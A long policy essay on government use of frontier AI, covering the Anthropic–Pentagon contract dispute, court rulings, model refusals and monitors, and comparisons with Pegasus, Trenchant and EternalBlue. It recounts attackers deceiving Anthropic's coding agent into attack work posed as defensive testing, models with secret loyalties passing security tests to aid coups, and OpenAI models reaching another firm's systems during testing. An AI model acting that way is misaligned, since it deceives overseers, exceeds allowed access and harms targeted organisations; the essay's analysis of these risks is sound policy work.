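The two weapons conventions are unusual because they prohibit governments themselves from having certain weapons, with no exemption for national security. A state may not use a model to design a biological weapon, however it obtained the model. But the conventions allow defensive research, and an outsider would find it hard to tell from an agency's prompts whether its work was defensive. There is also no international inspectorate for biological weapons.

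A gap in surveillance law lets agencies buy commercial records about Americans, such as location data from phone apps, that they might need a warrant to demand. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court required a warrant for a week or more of phone-location records, but it did not decide whether the government may buy similar data. Sorting through such records for millions of people used to take more analysts than any agency had, but a capable model could do it cheaply.

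People who suspect that they are under surveillance also struggle to challenge it in court. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court ruled that lawyers and journalists could not sue because they had not shown that the government was certain, or nearly certain, to intercept their communications. A promise to use a model only lawfully would therefore permit much of what most people would call mass surveillance, and few of those affected could challenge it.

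A commander who acts on a model's advice in combat is still responsible for distinguishing soldiers from civilians and for weighing civilian harm. Weapons review rules are less certain to apply to the model. The United States has not joined the treaty that requires most of its allies to review new weapons, though the Pentagon's own policy requires reviews. A drone that fires by itself plainly needs a review, but a language model that ranks possible targets for a human officer may not count as a weapon, even if the officer nearly always accepts its ranking.

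The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, last revised in January 2023, allows autonomous weapons but requires designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must approve most lethal systems that choose their own targets, once before development and again before deployment. The deputy secretary can waive this review in cases of urgent military need. Congress requires the Pentagon to report changes to the directive within 30 days, but the Pentagon does not need approval to make them.

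Policy on AI for national security is just as easy to change. In October 2024 the Biden administration issued a framework that forbade agencies to use AI for certain purposes, such as unlawfully suppressing free speech or removing humans from decisions to launch nuclear weapons. The Trump administration has focused more on giving staff access to AI, as in the presidential memorandum of June 2026. An April 2025 memo from the White House budget office requires civilian agencies to test high-impact AI and keep humans overseeing it, but exempts national security systems.

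### What Anthropic refused

Anthropic's rules for the Pentagon were already looser than its rules for everyone else. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that by January 2026 the Pentagon rules allowed offensive cyber operations, foreign intelligence analysis and some intelligence collection. They had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

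In the autumn of 2025, the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. Officials told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept the "all lawful uses" term. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026, Hegseth ordered that similar wording go into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, exchanged drafts for three months. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic also argued that AI had changed what was possible in surveillance "in ways that existing law was not written to address". The rules on buying data support this second point.

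On 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing essential suppliers, to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are difficult to reconcile, since together they imply that the same company is both dangerous and indispensable.

Amodei refused on 26 February, and President Trump and Hegseth announced the ban the next day. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The following morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

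### The case for each side

The Pentagon worried that Claude might fail in the middle of an operation because its maker disapproved. Anthropic trains some restrictions into its models, and these had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked, according to the D.C. Circuit's majority opinion. There had also been a dispute about Claude's use in a military operation overseas. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic had suggested officials could call the company in real time to request an exception to one of its limits. A commander could reasonably find that arrangement unacceptable.

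Thayer (2026) makes a broader argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration. He accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but he objects when a supplier that the military depends on keeps control over lawful uses. His objection has a good democratic basis, because voters can replace a president but have no say over who runs Anthropic.

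The facts in the California court's record favour Anthropic. Once Claude was running on Pentagon systems, the company could not see prompts, alter the model or shut it down. The refusals the government cited most often came from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked to fix them when it found out. The dispute over the military operation began when an unnamed Anthropic executive made a comment to a software supplier. Anthropic did nothing to stop Claude's use in the operation, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to it.

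The Pentagon had also accepted the same two limits for some time. While they were in force, it granted Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The Pentagon therefore had reasonable grounds to buy from someone else, but very little evidence that Anthropic would sabotage anything.

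### Two designations and two rulings

Hegseth used two statutes, and the difference in their wording largely explains why Anthropic won in one court and lost in the other. Section 3252 of the military code concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a national security system, while section 4713 of the procurement code covers "any person" who may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it.

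Judge Rita Lin set aside the section 3252 designation on 27 August. She read that law as aimed at covert acts, and found that openly insisting on contract terms does not make a supplier an adversary. She also found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied it a fair process. The government conceded in court that no statute authorised Hegseth's wider ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic.

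The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the section 4713 exclusion on 25 September by two votes to one. It had refused to suspend the exclusion in April because, Krumins and Ligon recount, it was reluctant to manage the Pentagon's AI supply during an active conflict. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic's petition quotes the majority as reading "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control". Under that definition, training a model to refuse a task is manipulation even if Anthropic's intentions are good.

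Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that she would have limited "manipulate" to subversive or deceptive acts, because the words around it include "sabotage" and "maliciously". The article suggests that under the majority's reading, a software company might be a supply chain risk because it can cut off a customer for not paying or because it can send out updates. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress's words pointed to different threats.

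Henderson's reading is more convincing. If every control over how a product works is manipulation, the reference to malice has almost no effect. The majority can reply that Congress wrote "any person" in this statute and "an adversary" in the other, which suggests that it wanted the power in this one to be wider.

The courts disagree more directly about free speech. Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) describes the majority's reasoning. Anthropic had argued publicly for AI safety for years, and the Pentagon kept giving it work. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk only after the company rejected the contract term, so the majority concluded that the designation arose from a contract dispute and was not retaliation for Anthropic's speech.

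That timeline is good evidence about why the talks ended, but it does not explain why the measures that followed were so severe. In his memo justifying the designation, Michael complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and the president's ban covered agencies that have nothing to do with weapons. The appeals court was reviewing only the Pentagon's exclusion, while Lin was also reviewing the wider measures.

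For now, both rulings stand. The appeals ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) points out that the ruling does not bar Anthropic from the federal government as a whole. Contractors cannot easily tell how far the Pentagon's exclusion reaches. For instance, a question raised in National Law Review is whether a company may still use an accounting tool built on Claude if the tool indirectly supports a defence contract.

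On 18 November the government opposed Anthropic's request for a rehearing by the full appeals court, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). That argument is hard to accept if the ruling applies to ordinary software features. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018.

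### Whether a contract can bind a state

An American agency can agree to limits on how it uses a model, and a company can sue if the agency breaks them. Such claims usually go to the Court of Federal Claims, which can award money but generally cannot order the agency to stop. The agency can also end most contracts at its convenience. If the evidence is secret, the company may get nothing. In *General Dynamics v. United States* (2011), a dispute over a cancelled stealth aircraft, the Supreme Court granted neither side relief because a trial would have exposed state secrets.

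Anthropic was in a weaker position than an ordinary supplier. It could not see how the Pentagon used Claude, so it would probably have learned of a breach only from a leak or a whistle-blower. The Pentagon also used Claude through other companies' platforms, and those companies were the ones that had agreed to Anthropic's usage policy, so Anthropic might have had to make its claim against a partner that had done nothing wrong.

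Still, the Pentagon spent months negotiating over clauses that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing, when it could have accepted them and ignored them in secret. This suggests that it expected its own lawyers and contractors to take the clauses seriously. A contract can therefore restrain a government that means to keep its word, and gives officials inside it a reason to refuse an order. It offers much less protection against a government that can find another supplier, and Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many to choose from.

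Contracts are weaker still against foreign states. American courts can hear claims against a foreign government over its commercial dealings, but collecting any money they award is often difficult. A state that downloads published weights may never deal with the developer. Meta's licence for its Llama models prohibited military use, but Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese military had built an intelligence tool on one of them. Meta could only object to this use. In November 2024, it waived the prohibition for American agencies and their contractors.

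### What other developers accepted

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the ban on Anthropic, and Google and xAI also agreed to broad terms. None of the full contracts is public, so the table relies on what OpenAI published and on press reports about Google and xAI.

| Developer | Permitted use | Stated limits |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (rejected) | Lawful uses, with two exceptions | No mass surveillance of Americans and no lethal autonomous warfare |
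| OpenAI | All lawful purposes | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans; no independent control of autonomous weapons where law or policy requires a human |
| Google | Any lawful government purpose | A statement that the system is not intended for mass domestic surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without suitable human oversight |
| xAI | All lawful uses | None made public |

OpenAI's limits sound like Anthropic's but depend more on existing rules. Its weapons clause applies only where law or Pentagon policy already requires human control. The main policy is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon can rewrite. OpenAI has said the contract refers to the rules as they stood when it signed. If that is right, today's directive would still apply to OpenAI's models even if a later secretary relaxed it. Google's wording reads more like a statement of intentions, and the reported agreement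 gives Google no right to veto lawful operations.

OpenAI relies more on technology and people. It agreed to provide its models only through the cloud, kept control of its safety filters and planned to involve employees with security clearances. In principle this is better than a clause that nobody can check. In an internal memo that leaked in March, Amodei dismissed the arrangement as "safety theater", but he was writing about a rival that had just taken over his company's business, and outsiders cannot test either account. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a court brief supporting Anthropic.

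### Models that refuse less

Developers also change the models themselves for government customers. Anthropic's Claude Gov, which the Pentagon began using in March 2025, refuses less often when it handles classified material. An ordinary model might decline to analyse a captured document about explosives because it cannot distinguish an intelligence analyst from a bomber. Anthropic knows who the customer is for Claude Gov, so some refusals would only hinder the customer's work.

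The separate safeguards are weaker too. Claude Gov's monitor gives prompts a risk score but cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. Before each new version is used, the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test it with prompts that imitate real work. Anthropic answers their questions but does not run the tests. The Pentagon can use these checks to find out whether the model will do what its users want, but they are not designed to show anyone else whether those users are asking for something they should not have.

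Removing a model's refusals leaves more decisions to the agency's chain of command and its lawyers. This is reasonable for an analyst whose job involves reading about explosives. It is riskier for domestic surveillance, because a refusal might be the only check that anyone outside the agency could build into the process.

The D.C. Circuit's ruling makes it harder for a developer to keep such refusals. A trained-in refusal or a filter like those OpenAI kept changes how a model works, which a contract clause does not. On the majority's reading of "manipulate", either could expose a developer to exclusion if it blocked a use the Pentagon considered lawful and necessary. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation* warns that the power could now be used against any domestic supplier whose restrictions conflict with what the government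 wants to do. Unless the full court overturns the ruling, a developer that wants to limit military use has a reason to do so only by contract, even though contractual limits are the easiest for the government to break unnoticed.

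## What licensed weapons, spyware and hacking tools show

Governments have authorised transfers of weapons and hacking tools for decades, and authorisation has failed in three ways. Licensed customers have misused what they bought, and the Israeli spyware Pegasus is a well-documented example. Insiders have diverted tools to other buyers, as when an executive at the American contractor Trenchant sold hacking tools to a Russian broker. Thieves have taken tools from their lawful holders, including the NSA's EternalBlue, which criminals and foreign states then used. US inspections of some exported arms give a rough idea of how much a licensor can find out after delivery.

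### Pegasus and its licensed customers

Pegasus, made by the Israeli company NSO Group, lets a government agency secretly read what is on a phone, often without the owner tapping anything. NSO needs an export licence from Israel's Defence Ministry. NSO's *NSO Transparency Report*, published in 2021, says that the ministry examines potential customers' human-rights records and that NSO had rejected more than $300 million in sales after its own reviews.

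Control was weakest after the sale. According to The Jerusalem Post, NSO conceded in the same report that it was "unable to monitor immediate use". It could investigate complaints and end contracts, but only after it learned of abuse. In July 2020 a Tel Aviv court refused to order the ministry to revoke NSO's licence, according to Amnesty International's *Court rejects bid to revoke notorious spyware firm NSO Group’s export licence* (2020).

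In November 2021, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added NSO Group to its Entity List. *Commerce Adds NSO Group and Other Foreign Companies to Entity List* (BIS, 2021) cites evidence that NSO had supplied spyware to governments that used it against officials, journalists, activists, academics and embassy workers. Since then, anyone sending NSO items covered by the Export Administration Regulations has needed a licence, which BIS refuses by default. The listing made it harder for NSO to buy American technology, but it did not cancel NSO's Israeli licence or take Pegasus away from anyone who already had it.

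A month later Israel tightened its own conditions. Buyers of Israeli cyber technology had to sign a declaration that they would use it only to investigate and prevent terrorism and serious crime, and Israel could limit or disconnect the system of a country that broke the terms, according to the Associated Press article *Fearing misuse, Israel tightens supervision of cyber exports* (Federman, 2021). Forrester (2021) describes an appendix under which criticising the state does not in itself count as terrorism. The announcement came days after news that someone had used NSO spyware to hack 11 US State Department employees.

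The new terms did not end the abuse. The Citizen Lab's *Targeting Democracy* (2026) concludes with high confidence that someone used Pegasus in 2026 to hack the rector of the University of Belgrade, a prominent supporter of Serbia's student protests. Investigators found that at least 14 other people in Serbia were targeted with advanced spyware that year, though not always with Pegasus. NSO maintains that it sells only to vetted government agencies. If so, whoever hacked the rector was authorised to use Pegasus and broke the rules only in the choice of target.

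### What a court could do about Pegasus

Meta's WhatsApp sued NSO in October 2019 for using its service to attack about 1,400 devices. NSO claimed immunity, arguing that it acted for foreign governments. Lawfare's *Unpacking WhatsApp's Legal Triumph Over NSO Group* recounts that a federal appeals court rejected this claim in 2021 and the Supreme Court declined to intervene in 2023.

In *WhatsApp v NSO Group* (2024), Judge Phyllis Hamilton of the US District Court for the Northern District of California found NSO liable for breaking the federal law on computer intrusion, its Californian equivalent and WhatsApp's terms of service. NSO argued that its government clients operated the Pegasus spyware and collected any information. Hamilton answered that the intrusion law also covers people who conspire with the operator. She inferred intent because NSO had redesigned Pegasus to avoid detection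 after WhatsApp fixed the original security hole.

Israel's export controls had done little to restrain NSO's customers, but they helped keep the Pegasus code from a US court. NSO offered the code only to Israeli citizens in Israel, and suggested that WhatsApp could apply for an Israeli export licence if it wanted to use the code in California. Hamilton called this impracticable and penalised NSO for failing to produce evidence.

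In 2025 a jury ordered NSO Group to pay WhatsApp $444,719 in compensation and $167,254,000 in punitive damages, but Judge Hamilton cut the punitive damages to about $4 million, according to Bloomberg Law. The reduced total is roughly $3,200 for each targeted device. CyberScoop's *Judge forbids NSO Group from targeting WhatsApp users* reported that she also permanently barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp's users. NSO appealed against the liability findings, the damages and the injunction, according to Knight Institute's *WhatsApp v. NSO Group* (2026).

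The injunction has been hard to enforce. In June 2026 Meta alleged that NSO was again trying to trick WhatsApp users into opening malicious links (Singh, 2026, *Meta declares war on Israeli spyware firm*). In October Hamilton refused to hold NSO in contempt. WhatsApp had relied on one Meta investigator, who linked 23 new accounts to NSO. It withheld details of how he did so because they could help spyware makers avoid detection. Hamilton called this "a calculated risk" (Smalley, 2026, *Judge denies WhatsApp’s bid to hold spyware maker in contempt*). A second reason for the refusal was that the order restricted NSO from making new accounts but did not clearly ban it from using old ones (Dreid, 2026, *NSO Avoids Contempt As WhatsApp Says It's Still Hacking*).

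WhatsApp also had advantages that most victims lack, including money, technical evidence and a base in California. By the time of the 2024 judgment, American courts had dismissed suits by a Dutch citizen, Salvadoran journalists and the widow of the murdered Saudi journalist Jamal Khashoggi, mainly because the events happened abroad. An appeals court later revived the Salvadoran journalists' case.

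The US blacklisting of NSO may not last either. The company spent at least $7.6 million on lobbying between 2020 and 2024, according to *Will NSO's US Lobbying Pay Off Under Trump?* (Panagiotopoulos, 2026). NSO's new chairman, David Friedman, was President Trump's first ambassador to Israel and hopes to sell to American police agencies.

The most relevant fact about Pegasus for AI is that NSO could cut off a customer's access. Court filings unsealed in 2024 showed that it had disconnected ten government customers over abuse. That probably protected some people, but NSO first had to find out about the abuse and then be willing to lose a paying customer. A developer that cannot see a government's prompts, as Anthropic could not at the Pentagon, has about as little knowledge of how its product is used as NSO had.

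### An insider at Trenchant

Trenchant, a division of the defence company L3Harris, finds unknown flaws in software and builds tools, called exploits, to attack them. It sells to intelligence agencies in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Peter Williams, an Australian who became its general manager, used his access to a secure network to steal at least eight exploit components between 2022 and 2025. He sold them to a Russian broker that openly advertises the Russian government as a customer, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty*.

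Williams's contracts with the broker included payments for continuing support, so the buyer also got some expert help. He pleaded guilty to two counts of trade-secret theft in October 2025. On 24 February 2026 a judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. Linwei Ding, who took Google's designs for AI supercomputers, received less than a year under the same trade-secret law. One likely reason for the difference is that Williams sold finished weapons to a broker serving a hostile state.

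Prosecutors put the contractor's loss at $35 million. Zero Day, a cybersecurity newsletter, traces the figure to Williams, who told the FBI he thought two of the eight tools were worth about that much. The companies gave the court their own evidence under seal, and the judge set restitution at $10 million. Williams had expected to earn about $4 million from the sales.

These sums do not measure the harm to people whose devices the buyers attacked. Prosecutors said the tools could have opened millions of devices and that buyers had probably used them against many people, but did not identify any victims. The defence replied that Williams had chosen the tools he thought least harmful, and that nobody had shown he knew a government would get them. On the day Williams was sentenced, the Treasury sanctioned a Russian company, Operation Zero, for buying the tools. Nextgov's *Treasury sanctions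 Russian firm* (2026) reports that the company had resold them to at least one unauthorised user, and that the sanctions were the first under a 2023 law on trade-secret theft.

Choosing customers carefully could not have prevented this, because the tools went straight from the supplier to the broker. Vetting by nationality would not have helped much either, because Williams was a citizen of a close ally and had worked for Australia's signals intelligence agency. Trenchant's internal controls failed badly. After the FBI warned the company in October 2024 that a foreign broker had some of its tools, the company had Williams oversee the inquiry. He let a subordinate take the blame and lose his job, and he kept selling tools.

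An AI developer could make the same mistake by letting one executive control access to the weights, the logs and any investigation. The two-person approval in the draft SL5 standard would help, but less if one approver worked for the other.

A kit of 23 iPhone exploits, described in Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026), may also show where such tools end up. During 2025 Google saw it used first by a customer of a surveillance company, then by a suspected Russian espionage group attacking Ukrainians, and finally by criminals in China stealing cryptocurrency. Google does not know how the kit spread but suspects a second-hand market. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, two former L3Harris employees told TechCrunch that Trenchant had developed at least part of it. If they are right, the criminals were using a tool built for allied intelligence agencies. The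 public evidence does not establish whether Williams was involved.

Coruna does not work on the latest version of iOS, and Google urged iPhone owners to update. Most exploits lose their value as people install security updates.

### EternalBlue and the WannaCry attack

The NSA developed EternalBlue for its own use, so it did not need an export licence. The tool exploited a flaw in Windows file sharing to let an attacker run programs on a computer over a network without its user doing anything. The Washington Post reported in May 2017 that the agency had used it for more than five years. Some officials had considered the tool so dangerous that they discussed telling Microsoft about the flaw, but the agency kept the flaw secret because the tool produced such good intelligence.

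A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began releasing NSA hacking tools in August 2016. According to the Post, the NSA warned Microsoft once it learned of the theft. Microsoft issued a patch on 14 March 2017, and the Shadow Brokers published one of the tools, EternalBlue, on 14 April. On 12 May, attackers released WannaCry, a program that used EternalBlue to spread between computers, locked their files and demanded a ransom to unlock them.

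WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. The UK's National Audit Office found that it disrupted about a third of England's National Health Service trusts, the bodies that run its hospitals, and estimated that they cancelled around 19,000 appointments. The British health department later estimated that the attack cost the service £92 million. Most of the affected computers did not have Microsoft's fix, so the NSA shares the blame with the organisations that had not updated them.

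The NSA had no means of stopping the attack. A British security researcher, Marcus Hutchins, halted the first wave by registering a web address that WannaCry looked up before it spread. He did not know beforehand that this would work. The United States and Britain blamed North Korea, and in 2018 American prosecutors charged a North Korean programmer, Park Jin Hyok, over the attack. EternalBlue also helped spread NotPetya, a Russian attack in June 2017 that the White House estimated caused $10 billion in damage.

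Nobody has publicly established how the Shadow Brokers got the tools. They may have hacked a computer outside the agency, or an insider may have given them the tools. One NSA contractor, Harold Martin, was sentenced to nine years in prison in 2019 for taking home a vast quantity of secret material, but prosecutors never accused him of passing it to the group. The case is usually described as theft from the lawful holder, but if an insider supplied the tools, it would have more in common with Trenchant.

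Using a hacking tool can also let the target copy it. In 2019 the security company Symantec reported that Buckeye, a hacking group widely linked to China, had used a version of another NSA tool at least a year before the Shadow Brokers leaked it. Symantec thought the group might have reconstructed the tool after observing an NSA attack. The target of an AI-written exploit could copy the exploit in the same way, but would not get the model that wrote it.

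EternalBlue gives some idea of what might happen if an agency lost the weights of a model that was good at hacking. It relied on a flaw that Microsoft could repair, and every organisation that installed the repair was safe from it. A stolen model would be more dangerous in this respect, because it could look for new flaws after each repair. But EternalBlue was easier to spread and use than a large model would be, because it was small enough to post on the internet and ran on ordinary computers.

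### Inspecting exported arms

American officials check on exported arms through two main programmes. The State Department's Blue Lantern covers weapons that companies sell abroad under licence. The Pentagon's Golden Sentry covers weapons that the US government itself sells or gives to other countries.

State can run a Blue Lantern check before it approves a licence or after delivery. Embassy staff may ask the buyer whether it placed the order, confirm that an intermediary exists, or visit the site where the goods are supposed to be. State usually completes between a few hundred and about a thousand checks a year, and receives tens of thousands of licence applications. In many years, roughly a fifth or more of the checks have had unfavourable results.

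That figure of a fifth probably overstates how often buyers divert American arms, because State picks out suspicious transactions to check, and these should fail more often than exports as a whole. An unfavourable result may also mean only that a company on the application was unreliable or that the paperwork was wrong. A check that stops a bad sale before delivery is a success for the programme.

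Golden Sentry applies stricter monitoring to sensitive equipment such as portable missiles and night-vision devices. Officials record serial numbers, inspect storage sites and normally count the items every year. In January 2024, the Pentagon's inspector general reported that inventories in Ukraine were overdue for more than $1 billion of the $1.7 billion in equipment that needed these checks, or 59% by value. The main difficulty was sending a small staff to count weapons in a war zone. The inspector general did not investigate whether anyone had diverted the equipment, so the overdue inventories do not establish that any of it was missing.

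Officials could not learn from even a complete count of weapons how a customer had used them. The GAO reported in 2022 that the Pentagon had administered at least $54.6 billion in military support to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates between 2015 and 2021. Both countries were fighting in Yemen during that period, and air strikes had killed many civilians. The Pentagon had not reported any possible unauthorised use of the equipment, and the State Department could not show that it had investigated any. In another report that year, the GAO told both departments to improve their policies on misuse in Central America, where Guatemalan authorities had used American-supplied vehicles to intimidate US embassy staff.

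Inspectors also need the host government's cooperation. The Commerce Department runs its own checks on dual-use exports, and for years it struggled to get timely permission for visits in China. Under a policy adopted in October 2022, it restricts exports to a company if the host government prevents a check for 60 days, and considers adding the company to the Entity List after another 60 days. This gives the host government a reason to cooperate, and Commerce could write a similar condition into a licence for model weights.

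The visit would reveal less about weights than about missiles. An inspector who finds all 50 missiles in a bunker knows that nobody has sold one, but the inspector would have to examine logs and network connections to look for hidden copies of a weight file. Inspecting for misuse would be harder still, because the licensor would have to read the customer's prompts, which an intelligence agency is unlikely to allow.

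### How far the comparison goes

The table matches each case with the AI transfer it most resembles.

| Case | Closest AI transfer | Most important difference |
|---|---|---|
| Pegasus | A government uses a model that the developer cannot monitor but could disconnect | Pegasus has one purpose, so improper targets are easier to define than improper uses of a general model |
| Trenchant | An employee of a developer sells weights or model-written exploits | An exploit stops working after a repair, while weights can help find new flaws |
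| EternalBlue | An agency loses weights that it holds on its own network | Weights are larger and need powerful hardware to run |
| Arms inspections | Officials inspect a licensed customer's data centre | Inspectors can count missiles but cannot count copies of a file |

These cases are better evidence of how authorised transfers go wrong, and of how little a licensor can do afterwards, than of how often they go wrong. They are well known because the transfers failed, whereas a hacking tool that an agency used lawfully for ten years and then retired would normally stay secret. Only the arms inspections produce anything like a failure rate, and officials do not choose the cases they inspect at random.

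A provider can switch off access to a hosted model but cannot recall what the model has already produced, and government hackers would mainly want that output. If the NSA used a hosted model to find a flaw in Windows and write an exploit for it, the agency would have something much like EternalBlue and would again have to choose between telling Microsoft and keeping the flaw secret. A capable model could also produce many more such exploits than human experts did, which would give the agency more to protect.

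## Does authorisation make a dangerous capability safer?

Pegasus, Trenchant and EternalBlue are cases where authorised transfers of hacking tools went wrong, but permission may still make a model safer than it would be in a thief's hands. The argument that authorised transfers deserve lighter treatment than theft has four premises:

1. How much harm a capability does depends on who holds it.
2. Governments can pick trustworthy holders.
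3. The conditions attached to a transfer keep working after it.
4. Theft removes both safeguards and accountability.

If all four premises are true, an approved recipient is less dangerous than a thief with the same model, and a government can reasonably approve good applicants quickly and spend most of its effort on preventing theft. Lutnick relied on at least two of them in his letter of 26 June, which cited diversion risks and safeguards as grounds for exempting the listed users of Mythos 5.

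### Harm depends on who holds the capability

OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) states that, because the same cyber skills serve attack and defence, risk "isn't defined by the model alone" and also depends on the user and the level of access. OpenAI applied this idea to GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that refuses less security work and can look for flaws in a compiled program without its source code. The same model that helps a vetted security company examine malware could help a criminal find a way into commercial software.

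Woodward and Rogoyski describe a real attack in which the danger depended on who was using the model. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The operators deceived Anthropic's coding agent into treating the work as defensive testing, then had it do an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work against about 30 organisations, a small number of which they broke into. If those organisations had hired a security firm to give the model similar instructions, the work would have been a routine test.

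The best objection is that a lawful holder may be the most dangerous one, as *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, Forethought, 2025) argues. People who want to seize power have usually needed many soldiers and officials to cooperate, and any of them might refuse. AI systems that could do the soldiers' and officials' jobs would remove that check.

Davidson and his colleagues describe several ways this could happen without anyone having to steal a model. A head of government or a general could replace staff with AI systems loyal only to that leader. The head of an AI company could build systems with a secret loyalty, such as military robots that pass their security tests and later take part in a coup. A few senior officials or executives could keep the best capabilities in weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking to themselves, and use them to gain power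 gradually.

This is a forecast about AI more broadly capable than humans, and no model released so far can replace an army. The concern about exclusive access applies sooner, because it requires only that a small group has something useful that everyone else lacks. An agency that alone holds an unfiltered model on a sealed network is much closer to that situation than a list of 100 organisations with access.

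A defender of the premise can accept all this, since the holder also matters in the work on coups. But that work suggests that legal status is a poor guide to how dangerous the holder is. It is more useful to ask how much power the holder already has, and whether anyone else could refuse to cooperate or stop the holder. Davidson and his colleagues therefore want developers to share frontier systems with several parties and to check the systems for secret loyalties. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. The Pentagon's agreements with OpenAI, Google and xAI partly meet this recommendation, but having several suppliers provides less of a check when they have all accepted broad terms.

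Accidents are a separate problem for the premise. In July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models had reached another company's systems during testing. OpenAI was entitled to run those models and did not intend to attack anyone. Competence is also a fact about the holder, so the premise could still hold, but officials would then have to examine how well an applicant can contain a model, as well as who it is and what it wants the model for.

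### Governments can pick trustworthy holders

Governments know things about applicants that developers cannot easily find out. A developer sees a company's application, payments and account activity. An intelligence agency may also know who secretly owns the company, or that foreign spies have already broken into its network. In the spring, it was American officials who suspected that one of Anthropic's foreign partners had ties to China.

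But this information is secret, which makes favouritism hard to detect. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* argues that the June executive order invites favouritism because it does not define a trusted partner. Because early access has no end date, a small group could in principle keep a model to itself indefinitely. The article also argues that the arrangement benefits the leading developers by giving their choices official backing and making it harder for smaller rivals to catch up.

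The article cites as evidence the law firm A&O Shearman's advice that companies approach the agencies early and position themselves for selection. This is weak evidence of patronage, since a competent lawyer would probably give the same advice about any selection without published criteria. It does suggest applicants expect contacts to help.

Secrecy also prevents officials who acted honestly from showing that they did. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* says that truly dangerous models probably need government oversight. But it also says it was hard to tell whether the June order came from concern about safety or dislike of Anthropic, because the administration was already feuding with the company.

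Published criteria would answer part of this objection. OpenAI wants to rely on objective tests and identity checks, automate more of them over time, and avoid having anyone "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It has a commercial interest in approving more customers, but this approach would leave less room for favouritism. It would do less to prevent betrayal. Trenchant's Peter Williams, for example, would easily have passed an identity check.

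Nobody seems to have worked out the harder criteria yet. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) proposed tiers of privileged AI access for cyber defenders. It left the rules for assigning people and organisations to tiers to later research, and suggested testing them with likely recipients first. Commerce had still published no such criteria when it approved the Mythos 5 users a year later.

People also disagree about who counts as trustworthy, most sharply when they represent rival states. In March 2026 a journalist asked the Chinese government about reports that the Pentagon was talking to AI companies about automated reconnaissance of China's power grids. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning replied that Washington makes technology companies serve its military targets, with grave effects worldwide, according to the ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the U.S. Using AI to Empower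 Cyberattacks* (2026). Eight days later, Chinese defence ministry spokesperson Jiang Bin warned that American military use of AI to affect decisions in war could undermine ethical restraints and accountability, as TRT World reported in *China warns US military use of AI could breach ethical limits* (2026).

The concern soon extended to particular models. According to people quoted in NDTV Profit's *China Is Getting More Anxious About Mythos Before Trump Meets Xi*, officials in Beijing saw Mythos as a potential offensive weapon and wondered why Anthropic would not let China use it for normal purposes. In September China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, named Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as risks to the country's critical infrastructure. Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, notes that Chen did not accuse anyone of using either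 model against China.

Beijing has obvious reasons to complain, and its own military researchers have trained systems on the outputs of American models. But American officials would be just as worried if Chen's ministry had an unfiltered Chinese model, even though Beijing would have authorised it. A licence does not reassure a government that expects the model to be used against it, and may give that government another reason to steal the model or speed up its own work.

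So a government can at best pick holders that are trustworthy by its own standards. That is good enough for preventing an engineered pandemic, because nearly every government wants to avoid one. In espionage and war, however, governments mostly judge holders trustworthy for being on their side.

### Conditions keep working after the transfer

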